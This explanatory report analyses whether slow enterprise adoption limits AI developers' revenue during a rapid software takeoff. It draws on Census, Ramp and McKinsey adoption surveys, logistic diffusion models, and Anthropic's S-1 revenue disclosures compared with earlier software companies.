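# Slow enterprise adoption as a limit on AI labor revenue during a fast takeoff

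## The argument that slow adoption limits AI revenue

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell businesses access to models that write software, draft documents and answer customers' questions. The models also help to build their successors. If they came to do most of that work, AI capability might rise in months by as much as it used to rise in years. The developers' income might not rise as quickly, because it comes from customers, and a large customer can take months just to approve a supplier.

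Levelpath, which sells purchasing software, surveyed enterprise software buyers in June 2026, most of them at organizations with more than 1,000 employees. *How Long Should an Enterprise Software Purchase Take?* (Rose, 2026) reports that 72% of AI purchases above $10,000 take eleven weeks or more, compared with 57% of traditional software purchases, and that a typical AI purchase takes about sixteen weeks. These times run from when the need arises to final approval, as IT Brew's *Why does buying software take so long?* explains. At a global finance company whose IT lead spoke to G2, a software-review business, seven groups must approve a new tool: responsible AI, legal, procurement, compliance, IT security, information security and architecture. Levelpath and G2 both have products to sell to frustrated buyers, so their figures call for some caution. Still, a three-month leap in AI capability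 could begin and end during one sixteen-week purchase, and the firm would then only have permission to start using the tool.

### Terms

- Software takeoff: a rapid rise in AI capability, over months to about a year, in which AI systems improve AI software on a largely fixed stock of chips. For example, AI agents find a cheaper way to train models, the developer trains better agents with it in the same data centers, and a few weeks later those agents find the next improvement.
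- AI labor revenue: what customers pay AI developers for work that people would otherwise do, or that would otherwise go undone. For example, an insurer pays for a model to draft its claim letters.
- Recognized revenue: the revenue that a company books in a period under accounting rules. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.
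- Run rate: a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a year. For example, Anthropic put its run rate at the end of 2025 at about $9 billion, in an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes.
- Adoption lag: the time between a technology being able to do a job and firms using it for that job. For example, if a model can reconcile invoices reliably in January and an accounts department first relies on it fourteen months later, the lag is fourteen months.

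The definition of a software takeoff assumes a fixed stock of chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a feedback loop in software alone from wider loops that also include chip technology and chip production. The wider loops might start more gradually, which would give customers more time to adopt AI.

The two Anthropic figures for 2025 differ by a factor of almost two but do not conflict, because one is a run rate and the other is revenue earned over the year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of sales to pay-by-use customers by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison also quotes. A developer with $600 million of usage sales in 28 days and $100 million a month in subscriptions would therefore report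 a run rate of $9 billion (7.8 plus 1.2), regardless of what it earned earlier in the year. In a growing business, the run rate is always higher than the past year's revenue. It matches next year's revenue only if sales stop growing, and overstates it if they fall.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A software takeoff lasts months.
2. Developers earn AI labor revenue only when buyers hand work over to AI.
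3. Handing work over requires changes inside firms, and those changes take years.
4. AI does not greatly shorten those changes.

Therefore, during a software takeoff, AI labor revenue grows more slowly than AI capability.

Revenue and capability have no common unit, so the conclusion needs a benchmark. A workable one is the revenue developers would earn if every firm gave AI each job as soon as AI could do it more cheaply than a person. The conclusion then means that actual revenue falls further behind this benchmark as the takeoff continues. Revenue could still grow very fast. For example, the conclusion would hold if a developer's sales tripled in a year while the work its models could profitably do grew thirtyfold.

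Estimates of how long a takeoff would last vary widely, and premise 1 assumes a length at the short end of the range. If a takeoff lasted five years, firms would have time to make many of the changes, and the argument would lose most of its force.

Premise 2 fits the way developers charge. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's customers mostly pay according to how much they use its models, which the company calls "pay-for-intelligence". Under such pricing, a tool that has passed every review still earns nothing if nobody uses it. Subscriptions make revenue depend a little less on use, since a firm can pay for seats it doesn't use. Developers could also bypass reluctant buyers. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, the podcaster Patel suggested that if a bank or a drug company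 did not want highly capable AI systems, the systems could start their own companies. Those companies' income would come from selling drugs or financial services, so it would not count as AI labor revenue as defined here, but it could fund a developer just as well. It would still depend on finding customers and, for drugs, on clinical trials.

Premise 3 covers much more than purchasing. Amodei, whose company would benefit from faster sales, described to Patel what happens when a large firm adopts Anthropic's coding tool. The tool goes through legal, security and compliance review. Executives who don't work closely with the technology have to be convinced that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get the tool. The firm also has to change security permissions and rewrite the old program that checks code before release.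 These steps take weeks or months, and it is hard to see how they add up to years. The argument that adoption takes years depends on deeper changes in who does which job and in what order, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the history of earlier technologies.

The argument depends most on premise 4, because the AI that improves faster in a takeoff might also help firms to change. Patel doubts the premise because, he argues, an AI can read a company's files in minutes, while a new employee needs months. If he is right, the conclusion would fail even if premise 3 were true of every technology before AI.

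### Growth rates

Comparing growth over a takeoff with growth over a normal business year requires converting between monthly and annual rates. If revenue multiplies by G in a year at a steady pace, it multiplies by the twelfth root of G each month and doubles every 12 × log 2 / log G months. Tenfold growth in a year is therefore about 21% a month, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Dividing the year's 900% increase by twelve overstates the monthly rate as 75%, which would compound to about 800-fold growth in a year.

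| Growth in a year | Growth per month | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.6% | 7.6 months | 1.7-fold |
| 5-fold | 14% | 5.2 months | 2.2-fold |
| 10-fold | 21% | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 30-fold | 33% | 2.4 months | 5.5-fold |

Half a year at a tenfold annual pace gives a little over threefold growth, well short of fivefold. Growth at that pace also accounts for most of the gap between run rate and recognized revenue. When sales grow tenfold over a calendar year at a steady pace, twelve times December's sales is about 2.3 times the whole year's revenue.

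### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who say that adoption puts a ceiling on AI revenue may mean any of three things. A level ceiling is a maximum amount of revenue while firms keep their present organization. A speed limit is a maximum growth rate for revenue, whatever level it finally reaches. A plain delay shifts the whole path of revenue later without changing its shape.

Suppose a developer has a run rate of $10 billion when a takeoff begins, and that it would grow tenfold a year for two years without obstacles. The table shows the run rate in billions of dollars under a fixed ceiling of $50 billion, a growth limit of threefold a year, and a six-month delay.

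| Month | No obstacle | Level ceiling | Speed limit | Plain delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| 12 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 32 |
| 18 | 316 | 50 | 52 | 100 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 316 |

At month 6 in the table, the level ceiling has had no effect, and the delay has reduced the developer's revenue the most. By month 24 the order has reversed, with the ceiling reducing revenue the most and the delay the least. So in a takeoff that is over within half a year, a delay matters a great deal, while a level ceiling may not matter unless revenue is already close to it. Revenue in a single month may not show which limit applies. The speed limit and the delay give almost the same revenue at month 12, as do the speed limit and the level ceiling at month 18, and only growth over the following months distinguishes them.

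Since the 1950s, economists have distinguished the delay before adoption from its speed and final level. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of hybrid seed among American farmers and described these three features by each regional curve's origin, slope and ceiling. His later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), shows that regions could differ in all three. Hybrids had reached 10% of corn acreage in parts of Iowa by 1936, but reached that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Iowa's farmers also went from 10% to 90% faster than Alabama's. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, use settled at roughly 30 to 60% of the acreage because the new seed did not pay on the poorer land.

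Two of his remarks carry over to AI. He wrote that the ceiling is "not unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. A ceiling on AI revenue would presumably also rise as models improved, which in a takeoff would happen every month. He also remarked that southern farmers started late largely for a reason of supply, because seed producers and experiment stations had not yet bred hybrids for the South, whereas differences in the speed of adoption after the start came mostly from demand. AI revenue can likewise fall short because developers lack chips, even when customers are willing to buy. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), an opinion piece whose writer worries about slow adoption in large enterprises, notes that Anthropic names computing capacity, rather than a shortage of buyers, as the present limit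 on its business.

The three claims are easy to confuse in conversation. In the interview with Patel, Amodei says that Anthropic's growth cannot go on forever because "the GDP is only so large". This is a maximum level, but it is set by the size of the economy rather than by how firms are organized. He also says that even very powerful AI might bring growth of three- to tenfold a year, which is a speed limit. Finally, he says that trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after such AI exists, or at a stretch five, which is a delay. He may well be right about all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

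### Whether the takeoff needs the revenue

Premises 1 to 4 concern revenue only. If they all hold, AI systems could still go on improving at full speed inside a developer's data centers while its customers were waiting for their legal departments. Slow adoption slows the takeoff itself only with a further premise:

5. A software takeoff cannot continue without AI labor revenue.

The definition of a software takeoff makes this premise harder to defend, since the chips are mostly in place when the takeoff starts. The developer still has to pay for them. Observer puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $518 billion over a decade, with some 80% owed whether or not customers use the capacity. But customers are only one of several sources of money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Zvi points out that Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash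 and short-term investments in mid-2026, most of what investors had ever given it.

Amodei says developers serve customers because without revenue they could not raise money, strike deals for computing capacity, or buy more of it the next year. That reason is good over several years but weaker over six months. When the stock of chips is fixed, serving customers also uses chips that could go to research. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing, earns $150 billion by serving customers with half of it, and trains new models with the other half. Higher demand than the developer expected leaves fewer chips for research, while lower demand loses the developer money but frees chips for research. Slow adoption might therefore help a takeoff for a few months.

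Adoption has a clearer effect on the stock of chips available at the start of a takeoff. Developers reserve data centers one to two years ahead, so they have to guess their future revenue. If Anthropic's run rate grew tenfold a year from about $10 billion at the start of 2026, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027; if it grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Amodei said a developer that bought enough computing for $1 trillion in revenue would go bankrupt even if it earned $800 billion. He therefore buys less than he would if he were sure of the adoption lag. A takeoff in 2027 or 2028 would run on the computing that developers had bought based on such guesses, even if revenue played no part once the takeoff was under way.

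People who study takeoffs also care about revenue because it could widen the gap between developers. A developer with better models can sell more, spend the revenue on chips, and use the chips to extend its lead. Davidson and colleagues expect that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while one that also involved chip production would spread it across many countries and industries. If customers could not adopt the better models during the takeoff, the leading developer would have little more money to spend on chips and could extend its lead only through research.

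## Measuring adoption: how many firms, how much work, how much spending

A law firm where one clerk has a $20 subscription and a software company whose agents write most of its code have both adopted AI, but the software company may pay thousands of times as much. The number of adopters is only one of four factors that make up AI labor revenue:

revenue = firms using AI × workers per firm × share of work handed over × price paid for that work

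If a million firms, each with 20 workers, hand over 2% of their work to AI, the AI does the work of 400,000 people. If developers charge $5,000 for a year of one person's work, they earn $2 billion a year. The share handed over can in principle exceed 100%, because AI labor revenue also includes payment for work that would otherwise go undone.

Because the factors are multiplied together, the multiples by which they grow are too. Revenue would grow tenfold if 1.5 times as many firms used AI, each firm gave it five times as much work, and the price rose by a third. Economists call growth from additional firms the extensive margin and growth from existing users the intensive margin. Existing users may hand over more work or pay more for it. The average number of workers per firm changes mainly when the mix of adopters changes, such as when many small shops start using AI.

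The amount of work that firms give AI models can rise while the price of that work falls. Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and bill payment, tracks how many tokens some of its customers buy. Tokens are the fragments of text that developers count to bill for the use of their models. Between late September and late October 2026, weekly token volume rose 37% but spending on tokens rose only 9%, so the average price per token fell by about a fifth. A developer's revenue may therefore grow little even when its customers give its models a third more work.

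### How quickly new adopters can arrive

Griliches fitted S-shaped logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn, and the same formula gives a limit on growth from new adopters. If F is the share of firms that have adopted and r is a constant that sets the pace, F rises by rF(1−F) per year. The factor F is there because firms learn from other users, and the factor 1−F because fewer firms are left to convert as adoption spreads. Dividing by F gives the growth rate of the number of adopters, r(1−F), which starts close to r and falls steadily.

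On this curve, the odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) multiply by e^r every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, which is 81 times as high. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.39/r.

If the spread from 10% to 90% takes ten years, r is 0.44, and the number of adopters can grow at most 1.55-fold a year. Tenfold growth in a year would require an r of at least 2.3, which means going from 10% to 90% in less than two years. Even then, growth would be close to tenfold only while very few firms had adopted. The table shows the growth factor for the number of adopters over one year, depending on how many firms use AI at the start of the year.

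| Share of firms at start of year | Ten-year spread | 1.9-year spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 10% | 1.5-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 25% | 1.4-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 50% | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |

How much growth can come from new firms adopting AI depends as much on how many firms already use it as on how fast adoption spreads. But published estimates of the share already using it range from a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten.

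### Three counts of adoption

The lowest figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to any business function, which brought in firms that use AI only for tasks such as marketing or bookkeeping. Readings from before and after the change are not comparable.

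On the broader question, 17.3% of employer businesses reported using AI in mid-November 2025 and 21.8% in late July 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. By early October the share was 24.6%. The Bureau then had to change the wording again, because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language. The first two readings after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term does not seem to have confused many respondents.

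Ramp's figure is more than twice as high. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp's cards or bill payment, and it counts a business as an adopter in any month the business pays for an AI product or service. TechInformed reported that about 56% had adopted AI by this measure in July 2026, and Ramp put the share at 56.8% in October. The index misses firms whose staff use free tools or pay from personal accounts.

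McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, surveys individuals about their organizations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, it received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, 36% of them from people at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted the responses by each country's share of world output. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one function.

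McKinsey also asked a more demanding question, whether organizations were scaling AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) beyond trials. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from the billion-dollar organizations said they were, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. An organization can be scaling agents in only one department, and IDM reports that no single function exceeded IT's 12%. In manufacturing the share was 3%.

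### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from firm size. The Census Bureau's headline share gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 30,000, and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in the winter of 2025–26. The employment-weighted figure is the better guide to revenue because a firm with many workers can buy more AI labor. Willison calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October, averaged over six rounds of the survey. McKinsey's sample leans heavily towards such firms.

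Ramp's customers are also not representative of American businesses, but their mix of industries explains little of the gap. In September 2026, 80% of Ramp's customers in the information sector paid for AI, as did 74% in finance and insurance and 50% in retail. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 40%, 34% and about 14% for the same sectors in the spring. Growth between the spring and September accounts for only a small part of the difference.

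Ramp's explanation is that surveys undercount AI use, particularly when the question is unclear or adoption is rising quickly. The Census Bureau's change of wording gives this some support. According to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, the share of firms reporting AI use on the old question rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Two months later, the broader question produced 17.3%. The person who fills in the form may also not know whether colleagues use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that reported using AI at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work.

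Still, undercounting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Firms that rely on free tools can answer yes to the Census Bureau but don't appear in Ramp's index, which should make Ramp's figure lower. But firms that chose Ramp to handle their payments are probably quicker than others in their industry to buy new software, and Ramp can count a firm with hundreds of staff as an adopter because of one employee with a company card. The Census figure is the more representative count of firms across the American economy, while Ramp's is better evidence of what happens to spending once a large share of a group of firms already pays.

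### What new adopters can add

The sources report different levels of adoption but surprisingly similar speeds. The table gives a logistic fit for each series, assuming that every firm will eventually adopt AI.

| Series | Start | End | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, old question, early 2024 to September 2025 | 4.6% | 10% | 0.50 | 9 |
| Census, broader question, November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.50 | 9 |
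| Ramp, September 2025 to September 2026 | 43.8% | 55.9% | 0.49 | 9 |

At this pace the number of adopters would grow about 1.4-fold over the next year by the Census measure and 1.2-fold by Ramp's. The three estimates are based on short periods, and some of their agreement may be luck. They also depend on the assumed ceiling. If no more than 70% of Ramp's customers ever paid for AI, the same two readings would imply an r of 0.86 and a spread of five years. But the number of adopters would then grow only about 1.1-fold in the coming year, because fewer firms would be left to adopt AI.

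Firms' own plans don't point to a sudden jump either. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and the answers have been good forecasts. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% expected to, and adoption by the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Over 20% expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, and the June readings were 20.6% and 21.7%. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the expected share was 20 to 23%, slightly below what the survey found that autumn. But firms did not make these plans during a software takeoff, and they might revise them if AI suddenly became much better.

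The number of firms that have not yet adopted AI limits how much new adopters can add to revenue, however quickly they decide. Since 55.9% of Ramp's customers already pay for AI, universal adoption would multiply the number of paying firms by 1.8. Even if the new adopters spent as much as existing customers, revenue from this group would less than double. In the whole economy, about a quarter of firms report using AI, so the number of users could at most quadruple. Weighted by employment, adoption could rise at most about threefold from last winter's level.

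A single developer has more room to add customers than the industry does. Ramp found that 43.8% of its customers paid Anthropic in September and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so either company could still grow by winning over firms that buy only from competitors. Developers as a group cannot grow that way, and most of any tenfold increase in their combined revenue would have to come from firms that already pay.

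### How deeply firms use AI

Most firms that use AI use it for few things, so they could use much more of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Where workers used generative AI, it was mainly for writing, analyzing documents and searching for information. Two-thirds of users used AI only to help people with their tasks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a forty-hour week.

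Hours of use are a poor measure of how much work employees hand over to AI, because an employee might spend five minutes instructing an agent that then works for a day. That kind of delegation still appears uncommon. In a note dated November 30, 2026, Ramp's economists concluded from spending data that people direct and supervise most of the AI use that firms pay for.

Widespread use can also bring in very little money. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* describes a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had completed the bank's training program. In 2026, 86% of them used AI, most of those daily, but 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached about 53% adoption among the general population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet,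 and most of the tools are free or nearly free. Such adoption shows that people will try AI quickly, but the price in the revenue formula is close to zero.

The number of large customers has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. Anthropic said that its customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose eightfold in six months, from 1,500 in December 2025 to 11,900 in June 2026, as Big Technology reports. Over the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to about 22%. Revenue may not have risen eightfold, because a customer that increases its spending from $90,000 to $110,000 also adds one to the count. Some of the 11,900 may also have been large new customers. But the number of large accounts could not have grown so much if firms had only been buying their first few subscriptions.

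The logistic formula helps explain why depth can grow faster than the number of firms. If AI does only a few percent of the work it could profitably do, then the economy is still near the bottom of the curve when adoption is measured by work rather than by firms, and the factor 1−F hardly slows growth. Growth could be fast if r were high, but r for work is not the same as r for firms, and we can't estimate r for work from counts of adopters.

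### The spread of spending per employee

In June 2026 Ramp began publishing how much firms spend on AI per employee, because it expected simple adoption to approach 100%. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the median paying firm spent $11.38 per employee per month. The median firm in the top 10% spent $611, and the median firm in the top 1% spent $7,449. These figures are the 95th and 99.5th percentiles of paying firms.

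The top 10% of firms spend 54 times as much per employee as the median firm, which is far more than adding adopters could raise total spending. Private employers in the United States have about 135 million employees. The table shows what these employers would spend per year if they all spent as much per employee as each group of Ramp's customers did in June.

| Level of spending | Per employee per month | Total per year |
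|---|---|---|
| Median paying firm | $11.38 | $18 billion |
| Top 10% | $611 | $1.0 trillion |
| Top 1% | $7,449 | $12 trillion |

These totals illustrate the size of the intensive margin and are not a forecast. The last one would be about three-quarters of all employee compensation in the United States, which Big Technology puts at $15.7 trillion for 2025. To pay that much, employers would have to cut payroll drastically or earn far more with the help of AI. The $1 trillion total is more plausible, at about 6% of compensation, but nothing in the data shows that an ordinary hospital or supermarket could profitably spend $611 per employee per month on AI.

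One reason for doubt is that the heavy spenders are unusual firms. TechInformed reports from Ramp's data that businesses backed by venture capital spend a median of $76 per employee, while those owned by private equity spend $7. Firms with fewer than 25 employees spend $23, and firms with 100 or more spend $3. Because larger firms each employ far more people, the median firm's spending per employee can be a poor guide to spending on the average worker. The median also leaves out how much the top firms spend in total, so $18 billion is not an estimate of what American businesses pay today.

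Spending per employee may also have little to do with how much the employees use AI. Ramp includes payments for tokens and rented graphics processors, which a young company might use to run an AI product for its own customers. A ten-person startup whose app answers a million questions a day would have an enormous bill per employee, even if its staff did their own work without AI. If its customers were businesses, the cost of serving them could be counted twice, first in the startup's payments to the model developer and again in the customers' payments to the startup. An economy cannot consist entirely of such firms, because someone has to be the final customer.

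AI accounted for 5.8% of non-payroll spending among Ramp's customers in September 2026. If they spent ten times as much on AI, it would equal 58% of their current non-payroll spending. Firms could cover some of that by dropping other software or outside contractors. Much of the rest would have to come from payroll or higher sales, and both usually require a firm to change how it works.

It is harder to judge how fast firms can move up the range. By September the median had risen to $15.70 and the top 10% to $813, although heavy users' spending had seemed to stall in August. At the June-to-September pace, the median would grow 3.6-fold in a year, three times as fast as the number of paying firms, and would reach June's top-10% level in about three years. The true pace may be slower. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* explains that late transactions can raise a month's figures after publication,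 and they raised July's figure for the top 1% from about $7,400 to $8,000. If June's median also rose after publication, less of the increase since then was real growth. But new paying firms probably pull the median down, in which case spending at firms that already paid in June grew faster than the median.

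## Revenue of AI developers compared with earlier enterprise software

Until autumn 2026, outsiders mostly had to estimate AI developers' revenue from leaks and run rates. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, then disclosed several years of recognized revenue. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. It therefore grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025.

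Anthropic added its third-quarter 2026 results to its S-1 in an amendment on November 2. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. The third quarter was still the latest reported when the shares began trading on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

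| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter | Growth if it continued for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.37 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 111% | 20-fold |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% | 9.6-fold |
| Q4 2025 | 2.05 | 48% | 4.8-fold |
| Q1 2026 | 4.72 | 132% | 29-fold |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 35-fold |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 4.7-fold |

The growth rates for 2026 come from *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, an article in the Turkish business magazine Ekonomist. The 2025 quarterly figures follow by subtraction from the full-year figure, first-half revenue of $1.16 billion, the second-quarter figure in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and Ekonomist's reported growth of 1,127% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

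One slow quarter is weak evidence that Anthropic is approaching a ceiling. Most coverage of the November filing focused on the fall in its growth rate from 144% to 47%, but Anthropic had also grown only 48% in the last quarter of 2025, and its growth rate then nearly tripled.

Newer figures exist only as run rates. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* puts Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion on October 31. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts it at about $71 billion on September 30.

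OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Its audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that this figure leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified it. For 2026 there are only conflicting press reports. In late September, Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, while in October PYMNTS put its annualized run rate near $50 billion. The reports may use different definitions, or one of them may be wrong. Until OpenAI files its own accounts, it is safest to treat the 2026 figure as a range.

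### How long earlier companies took

The table shows the first full year in which each business had revenue above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, based on the companies' annual reports. Salesforce's financial years end in January and Microsoft's in June.

| Business | Above $1 billion | Above $10 billion | Above $100 billion | Years from 1 to 10 | Years from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
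| Salesforce | 2009 | 2018 | not yet | 9 | |
| Amazon Web Services | 2011 or 2012 | 2016 | 2024 | 4–5 | 8 |
| Microsoft's commercial cloud | 2013 | 2017 | 2023 | 4 | 6 |
| Google | 2003 | 2006 | 2017 | 3 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 2026 | not yet | 1 | |

The starting year for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is an estimate because Amazon first reported AWS revenue separately in 2015, with figures going back only to 2013, when it was already $3.1 billion. Microsoft widened its definition of cloud revenue over the years, which probably shortened its second interval a little.

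Anthropic's revenue still grew tenfold in about a year when measured over the preceding twelve months instead of by calendar year. It passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Google, the fastest of the other companies, took three times as long. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing at its October pace, it would pass $100 billion before the end of 2026, but revenue over a full twelve months would take longer to reach that level.

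The comparison favors Anthropic in several ways. A Salesforce customer that doubles its subscription in December adds only one month of the extra revenue to that calendar year. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, so their extra spending counts at once. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, also point out that many have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. But usage billing can't explain the whole difference, because Google's advertisers also pay by use, for each click.

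Anthropic also sells through channels that earlier companies had to build. Financial Express reports that sales through the marketplaces of cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. A bank that already rents servers from Amazon can add Claude to its existing account, and its lawyers and security staff approved Amazon as a supplier years ago. Amazon had to persuade the same bank to store its data on another company's servers. Some of the changes that AI requires of firms therefore took place in the 2010s. This makes the comparison with Amazon unfair, but it is also a reason to expect fast growth in a takeoff, because those accounts would still exist.

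Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud providers differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's share as an expense, which is called gross accounting. For some partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps, which is called net accounting. The choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

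Net accounting would change Anthropic's growth only slightly. If cloud providers keep 20% of marketplace sales, it would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 2% in 2023 and by about 10% in the first half of 2026, a period in which annual revenue rose more than a hundredfold. The accounting method matters more when comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's in the same month.

Anthropic also spends more to earn a dollar of revenue than ordinary software companies do. Its computing and infrastructure costs equaled 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That share includes the cost of developing new models, but serving customers also takes a lot of computing. Anthropic needs more chips as it adds customers, whereas Salesforce can add a customer at little cost.

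### When the slowdown happened

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. The run rates show that most of the slowdown came in August and September. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), a blog post by the software investor Jason Lemkin, puts the run rate at $47 billion in May. The run rate rose 38% by the end of July, but only 9% over the next two months, or about 4.5% a month. In October it rose 14%, a pace that would increase it nearly fivefold if sustained for a year.

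Several commentators had expected weaker revenue. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) divided the quarterly totals into estimated months and concluded that the company had barely grown since July. PYMNTS reported in October that investors had cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion, presumably meaning the run rate. The run rate was already well above that by the end of October.

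Quarterly growth may keep falling even if monthly growth has recovered. If sales kept growing 14% a month through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $23 billion, 37% more than in the third quarter. This could look like a further slowdown in the next quarterly report, but it would mostly reflect how weak August and September were.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Price cuts explain only a small part of the fall in Anthropic's quarterly growth rate from 144% to 47%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage but no price cuts or discounts, revenue would have grown 52%. Sustaining 144% growth would have taken another $11 billion, and price cuts account for only about a twentieth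 of that. SaaStr considers price cuts the main explanation because it tries to explain only why Anthropic added $1.4 billion less revenue than in the previous quarter, and $600 million is about two-fifths of that amount.

The $600 million probably leaves out customers who switched to cheaper models. The average price that Ramp's customers pay per million tokens, across all developers, fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, partly because developers cut prices and partly because firms moved to mid-range models. The share of tokens from the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45% within about a month. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Anthropic's average price fell 22% after August 1 and OpenAI's fell 38%.

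If prices fell about as much for Anthropic's other customers as for Ramp's, and then held steady until the end of September, Anthropic's token sales must have grown about 40% in two months for its run rate to rise 9%. This estimate is rough, partly because it treats subscriptions as if they were billed by usage. More tokens also don't always mean more work, because agents can use many tokens on a simple task. But the estimate suggests that customers were still increasing their use of AI quickly while their bills rose slowly.

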